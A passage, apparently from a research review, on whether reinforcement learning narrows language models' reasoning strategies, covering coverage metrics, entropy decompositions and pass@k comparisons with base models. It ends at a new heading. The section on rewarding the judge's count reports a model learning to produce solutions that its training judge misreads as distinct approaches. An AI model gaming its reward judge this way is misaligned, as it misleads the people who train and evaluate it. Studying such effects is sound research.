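Their main measure is coverage, the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. Suppose a model writes 64 correct solutions, of which 60 use one approach, 3 use a second and 1 uses a third. A random draw of 16 always includes the first approach, and has a 58% chance of including the second and a 25% chance of including the third. Coverage is the sum, 1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83. An approach the model almost never uses therefore adds little to the score.

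Lee and colleagues trained two base models on MATH problems for 100 steps and measured coverage on 150 problems. Accuracy in the table is pass@1 on OlympiadBench.

| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO | Coverage before | Coverage after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.2% | 27.8% | 2.302 | 1.786 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 1.956 | 1.761 |

After training, both models were much more accurate and used fewer approaches. The comparison always uses the same number of correct solutions, because a model that solves a problem more often would otherwise have more chances to show a second approach.

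The evidence that coverage fell is strong for the 3B model. Coverage dropped from 2.302 to an average of 1.707 after GRPO over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.091, less than a sixth of the drop. Coverage also fell, from 2.129 to 1.791, when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. With 200 training steps instead of 100, it dropped further, to 1.450. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker because it comes from a single run, and the fall of 0.195 is only about twice the standard deviation between the 3B runs.

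The 150 problems are also fairly easy, because to be included, a problem had to be solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts by every version of the 3B model. On hard problems, where a second approach might matter most, the base model produces too few correct solutions to compare.

Sharpening should reduce coverage, because a model that shifts probability toward its most successful solutions will write the others less often. But coverage counts approaches without identifying them, so a model that gave up two old approaches and found a new one would show the same decline as a model that only gave up one.

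### Rewarding variety in wording

Several training methods reward diversity to prevent this narrowing. Lee and colleagues tested DQO, which rewards answers whose embeddings lie far apart, and two versions of DIVER, which give correct answers a bonus for differing from the others in wording or in equations. None of the three kept the base model's coverage. In the repeated runs of the 3B model, DQO averaged 1.690 and the two versions of DIVER averaged 1.613 and 1.753, with no clear improvement over plain GRPO.

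Yet DIVER did raise the diversity it rewards. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, the wording of its solutions became more varied. To find out where this variety came from, the researchers split the average distance between solutions into two kinds of pairs:

average distance = a × (distance within an approach) + (1 − a) × (distance between approaches)

The average distance between solutions can rise, making them look more diverse, even when more of them share an approach. Suppose that at first 60% of pairs of solutions use the same approach, with an average distance of 0.40 for those pairs and 0.60 for pairs that use different approaches. The overall average is 0.48. If the share of same-approach pairs later rises to 80% and the two distances rise to 0.52 and 0.64, the overall average increases to 0.544.

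The average distance between solutions can change because of changes in the distances within approaches, the distances between approaches, or the mix of pairs. In DIVER's actual training, greater distances within approaches accounted for 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity. In the version that rewards distinct equations, solutions with the same approach likewise came to contain more varied equations, while sets that mixed two approaches hardly changed. DIVER mainly taught the model to vary how it writes the same solution, which is the easiest way to earn the bonus.

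### Rewarding the judge's count

If rewarding varied wording makes wording more varied, directly rewarding varied approaches might do the same for approaches. Lee and colleagues tried this, using a cheaper open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to judge the approaches during training. In the main version, each correct answer in a group of n answers with the same approach earns a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct answers that share one approach earn a total bonus of 8/√8, or about 2.8, while eight split evenly between two approaches earn 8/√4, or 4.

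Coverage fell even further than under plain GRPO. The table gives the 3B model's coverage as measured by the judge used in training and by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training | Coverage, training judge | Coverage, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| GRPO with bonus 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| GRPO with smoothed bonus | 1.786 | 1.499 |
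| GRPO with bonus 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training, but fewer after training with the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge, which determines the bonus, mistakes for different approaches but an independent judge identifies as the same one. That explanation fits the reversal well. The bonus also had little effect on the Qwen judge's count, with only the smoothed version ending noticeably above plain GRPO. All these runs used one small model, so a stronger judge or a larger model might give better results.

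### Which part of the entropy disappears

A fall in a model's total entropy could mean that it makes fewer kinds of mistake, writes each solution in fewer ways, or has lost some correct strategies. Yu and colleagues separate these possibilities with an exact formula. Let p be the probability that the model answers a problem correctly. The entropy of its complete answers is then

H = H(success or failure) + (1 − p) × H(failures) + p × [H(strategies) + H(within a strategy)]

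H(failures) measures the variety among wrong answers. H(strategies) measures how evenly the correct answers are spread over different strategies, and H(within a strategy) measures how many ways the model has of writing out each strategy. This simplified formula assumes that every correct answer rests on valid reasoning. The full formula has two more terms for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

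In an invented example, a model starts with 50% accuracy. Its wrong answers fall into 16 equally likely kinds (4 bits of entropy). It uses four strategies equally often (2 bits) and writes each in four equally likely ways (2 bits). Two training runs, each starting from this model, raise its accuracy to 90%. After run A, the model still uses all four strategies but writes each in only two ways. After run B, it uses one strategy and writes it in eight ways.

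| Part of the entropy, in bits | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Variety among failures | 0.5 × 4 = 2.00 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 |
| Variety of strategies | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Variety within a strategy | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 |
| Total | 5.00 | 3.57 | 3.57 |

The two trained models have the same accuracy and the same total entropy, but the model from run A solves the problem in four ways and the model from run B in only one. In run A, the strategies' contribution to entropy rises from 1.00 to 1.80 bits only because correct answers have become more common. Yu and colleagues therefore track the effective number of strategies among valid correct answers, which is 4 before training, 4 after run A and 1 after run B.

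In runs with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, ordering six training methods by token entropy did not order them by accuracy. GTPO's token entropy fell almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but the method still reached 61.0% on MATH500 with the 3B model and 71.0% with the 7B model, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five benchmarks. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and had a lower average at 3B, but it had the best average at 7B. Each method had only one training run per model size, and two of the benchmarks contain just 30 problems, so noise in the accuracies could hide a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one.

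Part of the explanation is that wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones, on average, in all 12 trained models. When the researchers compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear for 10 of the 12. A model that gets more answers right therefore loses average entropy even if nothing else changes, and this loss is harmless. For example, if wrong answers average 0.5 bits per token and correct ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.34 bits.

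The effective number of strategies also fell modestly in every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report it. The 3B models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's number, and the 7B models between 85.9% and 96.2%. Models trained with GRPO kept 94.2% at 3B and 89.6% at 7B. The 7B Clip-Cov figure comes from a checkpoint saved before the run's accuracy collapsed to almost zero.

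The 3B model's decline is smaller than the 22% fall in coverage that Lee and colleagues found with GRPO, but the two studies used different training data, problems and ways of grouping solutions. They also used different measures. Rare strategies add little to the effective number of strategies but can noticeably raise coverage among 16 solutions, so coverage will fall faster if training mainly removes rare strategies.

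Yu and colleagues did not measure variety within an approach, so their data cannot show whether any real training run resembles run B. The DIVER experiment comes closest to run B, since variety within approaches grew while coverage fell.

### Counts in other studies

*DyJR* reports a much steeper decline in strategy counts. The base model used at least two strategies on 78% of the 50 problems, the GRPO model on 12%, and the model trained with *DyJR*'s own method on 58%. These counts include coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, but only the loss of correct strategies is harmful. The base model averaged only 18.6% on the benchmarks, so many of the strategies lost in training may have been bad ones.

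*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) avoids both this problem and the need for a judge. Its models translate questions into SQL, a database query language, and a program derives the strategy from the structure of each correct query. For instance, a query that joins two tables counts as different from one that uses a nested subquery. Two models had almost the same chance of producing at least one correct query in 128 samples (73.7% and 74.8%), but they produced 6.2 and 9.1 different correct strategies per question. Alongside its ordinary GRPO training, the more varied model also trained on a stored collection of diverse solutions from the base model.

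GRPO and three other methods retained only 30% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies, compared with about 60% for the model trained with a collection of stored solutions. Some of the apparent loss is due to chance, since even a second batch of samples from the base model would miss a few of its rarer strategies, but chance can't explain the difference between the methods. On some questions, the models trained without the collection settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used. Reinforcement learning can therefore sharpen a model towards one of its uncommon strategies instead of its usual one.

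*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with its own method, VEPO, which adds a reward for spreading probability over correct answers. Across eight correct solutions from each model to each of 441 MATH500 problems, the GRPO model averaged 2.31 strategies per problem and the VEPO model 2.68. Without a count for the starting model, these results don't show whether either model used fewer strategies after training.

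Fu and colleagues grouped the solutions by embedding distance, a method that did poorly in tests by Lee and colleagues. But Fu and colleagues removed the final answers first and used human labels to choose the cutoff. On separate pairs of solutions, 88% of the pairs the method grouped together shared a strategy, and it found 84% of all the pairs that shared one. The difference of 0.37 strategies is probably real, but some of it could be the same strategy worded differently.

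### Where in a trace the narrowing happens

A strategy can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because the model starts it but fails to finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separate the two cases using Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. A program can list every valid solution to a Countdown problem, so the study doesn't need a judge. They group solutions by their first number and operation. For example, when making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, the opening "4 ×" leads to both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

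They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and drew 320 samples per problem at several points in training. They also examined an openly released model trained with GRPO. In the table, breadth is the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once in the samples.

| Training run | Checkpoint | Accuracy (pass@1) | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
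| PPO | Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO | Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | Step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | Step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, breadth more than tripled before it shrank. The early rise probably reflects formatting more than new strategies, because the base model rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Because of this rise, whether training appears to reduce breadth depends on the starting point. Breadth fell by two-thirds after step 50 but ended no lower than in the base model. The later fall also appeared on 58 problems that the model could solve at both step 50 and step 275, from 56.4% to 28.6%.

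To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the program and measured how the model's probability for each token changed during training. For tokens before the first operation, the log probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats, which divides the probability by about 90. For tokens after it, the fall was 0.28 nats, which divides the probability by 1.3. The GRPO run showed the same pattern, with falls of 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

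At training step 275, giving the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and letting it continue raised the share of answers that correctly completed a solution with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. This is weak evidence that the model retained an ability it rarely used unprompted, because a model given the first step never has to choose it. At training step 50, when the model still used a much wider range of approaches, the same help raised the share by a similar factor, from 0.9% to 11.3%.

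Better evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used successfully at training step 50 but did not use in any of 320 samples at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the later model completed 52.9% of its attempts correctly and the earlier one 47.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Training had made the model stop choosing these openings without measurably reducing its ability to finish them.

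School problems show a similar change. In one, the task is to find how many cookies Henry baked last year, given that this year he baked 15 more than twice that number, dropped 5 and has 110 left. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem in 59 of 64 samples, and ten of those solutions worked backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and half of that is 50. After reinforcement learning, none of its 64 solutions worked backwards, and most set up the equation (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% for this model and by 41% for a 14B model.

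Training does not always narrow a model's approaches this much. OLMo-3 7B, which was trained on worked solutions and then on preferences before reinforcement learning, still solved the cookie problem backwards in 6 of 64 samples. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of its first calculation fell by only about 10%, while its average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.3%. Zhou and Li also trained a model on Countdown by imitation alone, using several program-written solutions per problem. It found 70.9% of valid solutions, compared with 26.8% for the GRPO model, but its accuracy was lower (33.3% against 42.9%). Narrowing therefore depends on the model's earlier training and on whether it is shown more than one solution to each problem.

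### When several approaches help

Losing an approach matters when a model makes several attempts at a problem, because attempts that share an approach tend to fail together. It does no harm to a user who wants one answer and gets a correct one. Suppose a model has four attempts and two approaches, one that succeeds half the time and one that never does, and nobody knows in advance which is which. If it picks one approach at random and uses it for all four attempts, its chance of at least one success is the average of 93.75% and 0%, or about 47%. If it makes two attempts with each approach, the chance is 75%, even though the average success rate per attempt is the same.

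Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions drawn from one, two or four approaches. With 16 solutions and a majority vote on the answer, going from one approach to four raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 45.0% to 57.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 supplied the approaches in these tests. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own, its gain shrank to 2.4 points.

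More approaches help only if the model can carry them out. In one experiment, two copies of Qwen3-4B were trained to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples with three different approaches, the other from examples with one approach in three formats. On problems whose alternative approaches the model could carry out, the first copy was 11.7 points more accurate. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could carry out, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

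*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a list of different outlines and a reasoning model follows one outline in each attempt. On mathematics benchmarks, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 6.7 points, and by up to 13.4 points after the researchers trained the outline writer for the task. They used base models to write the outlines because the reasoning models tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem.

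### How phrases can diversify while approaches disappear

Wang and colleagues found rising strategic-gram entropy during training, while most of these counts showed fewer approaches. Both can be true of the same model. For example, a base model might solve the triangle problem in three ways but open every solution with "let's denote", its only planning phrase, giving a strategic-gram entropy of 0 bits. After training, it might always use the bisector formula but add checks, so that "let's denote", "wait", "let me verify" and "let's double-check" are equally common. The entropy would have risen to 2 bits, while the number of approaches would have fallen from three to one. Pooling phrases from many problems can also raise the entropy while the solutions to each problem become more alike.

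The phrases can also miss the choice of approach, as they did in the remainder problem. In the cookie problem, the model chooses an approach when it writes either "Let x be the number of cookies" or "Henry now has 110 cookies". In Countdown, it does so when it writes a number and an operator. Zhou and Li found the largest changes at points like these.

Counting approaches could be an unfair test of Wang and colleagues' work in one respect, because the judge that Lee and colleagues used assigns each solution to exactly one group. A long trace that starts with the law of cosines but finishes with the bisector formula gets a single label. If training teaches a model to try several approaches within each trace, the traces can become more alike even as each one includes more approaches. Lee and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens during training, which left less room for multiple approaches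 than Wang and colleagues' limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Some evidence suggests that planning phrases can reflect real exploration. When Lee and colleagues later gave their two copies of Qwen3-4B an ordinary prompt for one solution, the copy trained on different approaches used phrases such as "another approach" about 40% more often than the copy trained on different formats. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy, 69.0% and 68.3%. Learning to look for other approaches can therefore produce more of these phrases, but the experiment does not show that a model that uses them more often tries more approaches.

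The counts of correct strategies and the Countdown results fit sharpening best, because the trained models mostly concentrate on solutions that earlier versions could write. Rising phrase entropy is compatible with both sharpening and recombination, the latter if the new phrases introduce checks and fresh starts that the model combines with familiar calculations. Neither kind of evidence tests whether the models invent new strategies.

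## What repeated sampling shows about problems the base model could not solve

Researchers can count approaches only on problems that a model solves many times. But if reinforcement learning produces new strategies, the clearest sign should be on problems where the base model fails. A few failures aren't strong evidence that the base model can't solve a problem, since it may only need more attempts. Researchers therefore let the base model and the trained model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and compare pass@k at large k.

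### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@256, one could draw 256 answers and record whether any is correct. For a single problem the result would be either 0 or 1, and it could change with the next batch. The standard estimator draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. It then gives the chance that a random selection of k of these answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

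C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If c of the n answers are correct, C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 49%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. This could happen, for example, if it made an easy problem much easier and a hard one ten times harder.

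| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 61.3% |

Both models are almost certain to solve A within 256 attempts. The base model has a 92% chance of solving B in that many attempts, and the trained model has a 23% chance. Across the two problems together, the trained model is ahead for up to seven attempts, and the base model is ahead from eight onwards.

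If the base model matches the trained one at large k, it could already produce the solutions, and training only made some of them more common. It would be evidence that the trained model can do something its base model cannot if it stayed ahead however large k became.

### Base models catch up

The debate began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues drew this inference in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They also tested two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The largest k was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23.

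The trained models were ahead at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Coding problems and mathematics problems with images gave similar curves.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

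| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base models could already solve nearly every problem that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

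The decline did not occur with every training algorithm. Of the six that Yue and colleagues compared, one, Reinforce++, ended about half a point above the base model's pass@256 on all three problem sets. The decline also isn't a limit on what a 7B model can learn, since a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at every k.

### ProRL and the questions lost in training

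A month later, ProRL drew the opposite conclusion, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundary. The paper took a 1.5B model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained it further with a version of GRPO designed to sustain exploration over a long run. This version penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically reset that copy.

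In *The Invisible Leash*, a later and larger study that shares four authors with ProRL, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled ProRL and its base model up to 16,384 times per question and recorded which of them ever solved it. For ProRL's second release, both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175.

ProRL's claim holds for some kinds of puzzle. On three of them, including one graph-colouring task, the first release kept its advantage over the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On another graph-colouring task, it raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, its success rate was 28% with one attempt, compared with the base model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it reached only 30%, compared with 40%.

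If training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains are good evidence of a real decline. The evidence is much weaker for some larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What a model never samples

The usual explanation for the small number of gains is the support argument. A model's support is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. Training can only favour answers that the model samples, so a correct solution with zero probability stays at zero. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also says that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains.

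Taken literally, the argument rules out nothing, because a language model gives every finite text a nonzero probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If a solution depends on twenty unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A computer drawing a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have about a 4-in-100-trillion chance of having found it. If training makes that solution common, saying that the base model could "in principle" have written it is true but uninformative.

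Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, and count a question as accessible if the model's success rate exceeds it. The number of sampled answers limits how low a threshold researchers can test. If all n answers are wrong, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1.2% for 256 answers and 0.02% for 16,384.

This practical version of the argument is more convincing, but it treats each problem separately, whereas every training update changes parameters that the model uses on all problems. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. Both occur together once in a million attempts, so sampling will almost never produce a success during training. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises both probabilities to one half, the success rate on the hard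 problem rises to about a quarter. The model has then learned, by recombining the two steps, to solve a problem on which it never earned a reward.

### Why models lose correct solutions

The support argument does not explain why trained models lose solutions they already had. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, prove that this can happen even when every answer is correct. (This is not the team behind the strategic grams.)

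One theoretical study treats planning as finding a route through a network of one-way connections. The model receives a start and a target and writes the points along the way, earning a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. The study analyses the basic policy gradient, the method from which PPO and GRPO derive. With these rewards, training amounts to imitating the model's own correct routes, and the probability of a wrong route falls towards zero. The study measures diversity by how far the model's probabilities for the next point are from an even split among all valid points. It proves that once the model has stopped choosing invalid points, the expected distance from an even split never shrinks from one update to the next.

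To see why, suppose a simplified model chooses between two valid routes with equal probability, and each update moves 10 percentage points to whichever route it sampled. After one update the split is 60/40 or 40/60. Averaged over many training runs, each route still has 50%, but each individual run now favours one route. With more updates, each run drifts towards a single route even if neither is better, much as a small population loses gene variants by chance.

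In an experiment with a very small transformer and a network of 100 points, training accuracy reached 100% while the number of different correct routes the model wrote kept falling. Eventually, it wrote only one route for each pair of start and target. Further training then reduced its accuracy on new pairs.

The theorem applies only partly to GRPO. When all answers in a group are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so this kind of drift stops. But when some answers are wrong, GRPO samples and reinforces the more common of two correct routes more often.

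Wang, Shen and colleagues also show that a penalty for moving away from the base model protects diversity. If two possible next points both always lead to success, the trained model chooses between them in the same ratio as the base model. But the penalty also lowers accuracy, because it holds back good choices that the base model rarely made. In practice, it protects diversity less dependably. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it.

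Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, examined which training updates reduce the diversity of a model's solutions. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

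They argue that a falling total can hide real gains. On three benchmarks, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these after the second training pass and 38 after the last. Many of these successes may be luck. If training changed nothing, a single success in 512 attempts, 256 from each model, is equally likely to come from either model. Five successes by the trained model and none by the base model are better evidence, because the chance that all five would come from the trained model is only 3%. Three problems met this standard at the end of training. There is much stronger evidence of losses. The trained model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

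Chen and colleagues have better evidence. They trained a model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but the researchers gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty, which shifts probability to answers the model has not tried. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A version that also trains on problems with a few successes raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The 10-point gain is three more problems solved out of 30, in a single run. On OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, the same method only matched the base model, at 78.5%.

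### Attempts to go beyond the base model

More attempts may not help when a task requires information that the model has to look up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, meaning models that can search a set of texts and read the results before continuing. It measures pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of searching. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up who the director is and then search for that person. With T = 1, it can only guess the nationality, however large k is.

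Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and the other by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five searches each.

| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
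| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when searches build on one another. Five gains against one loss are weak evidence for this, since six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Both kinds of search question together give ten gains against two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The contrast with imitation is clearer, because on dependent searches the GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed and missed only one that the imitation model solved.

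Another option is to help the model with problems it cannot solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sample a model 256 times on each problem, then choose ten problems it barely solves and ten just beyond its reach. They train the model on a teacher model's solutions to these twenty, then apply GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They run this cycle three times. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

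This is a large gain from very few examples, but it cannot all be attributed to reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found, and Yue and colleagues had already shown that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k.

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate its own training examples. They prompted it to solve school problems with different heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or breaking a problem into simpler ones. For each question and heuristic, they drew 128 solutions, discarded the wrong ones and used a second model to pick the one that followed the heuristic most closely. They then trained the model on up to 64 different solutions per question before applying GRPO.

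Compared with GRPO alone, adding this training before GRPO raised pass@64 on all six mathematics benchmarks, by between 2.3 points on HMMT 2025 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025. The extra training had little effect by itself. With four solutions per question, average pass@64 before GRPO was 47.0%, against 46.3% for the original model, so the benefit seems to come mainly from giving reinforcement learning a more varied starting point. The researchers' explanation is that when a model gives several approaches about equal probability and one fails, the update moves probability to the others. The model could already write these solutions when asked, so the problem may have been mainly that it rarely chose them, rather than that it couldn't carry them out.

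The basic pattern seems to hold in larger models too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a base model with one trillion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The early rise could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, but it was also learning to use a required answer format and was allowed progressively longer responses.

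### Lucky answers

All these comparisons count a problem as solved if the final answer is correct, so a model given many attempts can solve a problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models may benefit more from luck than trained models, because their answers vary more. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that the entropy of final answers fell by about half in ProRL, from 1.30 to 0.66, although average token entropy rose.

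To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. Coding problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test, also showed the pattern. The researchers then read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25 had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, five of six did for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six did for the trained model.

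Even careful readers can miss errors in a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues present a solution to an AIME problem by Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. After two failed attempts, the model writes "Let's try a different approach" and eventually reaches the correct answer, 73. But it gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, and the method is sound, so the example still supports the claim that the base model could already produce the approach. A strict checker would nevertheless reject the solution because of the arithmetic.

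Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts a correct answer only if the reasoning behind it is also valid. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B on five benchmarks and had a smaller reasoning model check each trace several times. They found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and that the comparison was more favourable to reinforcement learning under CoT-Pass@K than under pass@k.

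This measure depends heavily on the checker when k is large. If a model produces 50 lucky answers to a problem and the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Wen and colleagues therefore also report a version in which a trace counts only if it passes every check. This helps if the checker's mistakes are random, but not if it misses the same error each time. Artificial tasks in which a program can check every step avoid this difficulty.

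### Hidden solutions and familiar strategies

Sampling settings can also hide solutions. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. If a trained model starts a solution one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, the lower temperature reduces the second opening to about 2.5%, and top-p then removes it, so it never appears at any value of k. Some of the measured losses may therefore be solutions the model could still write under other settings. Yue and colleagues tested part of this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

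Pass@k, even when measured perfectly, counts solved problems rather than strategies. Two models can solve the same problems with different numbers of approaches, as the SQL experiment by Moussa and colleagues showed, and a model can solve a new problem with an old strategy. The agents that Zhai and colleagues trained seem to have done the latter. The researchers found that training had mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used. The agents improved mainly in how they used the information they found, and much less in what they searched for.

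## Experiments that test whether models learn to combine known skills

Researchers can use repeated sampling to compare a trained model with its base model, but they can only guess which parts of a solution the base model had already learned in pretraining. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they choose the skills. They train a model on single skills, then apply reinforcement learning to problems that combine some of them. They then test the model on combinations that are new or deeper than any in its training. If the model solves problems that it could not solve before reinforcement learning, that is evidence that it learned to combine the skills.

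### Invented string functions

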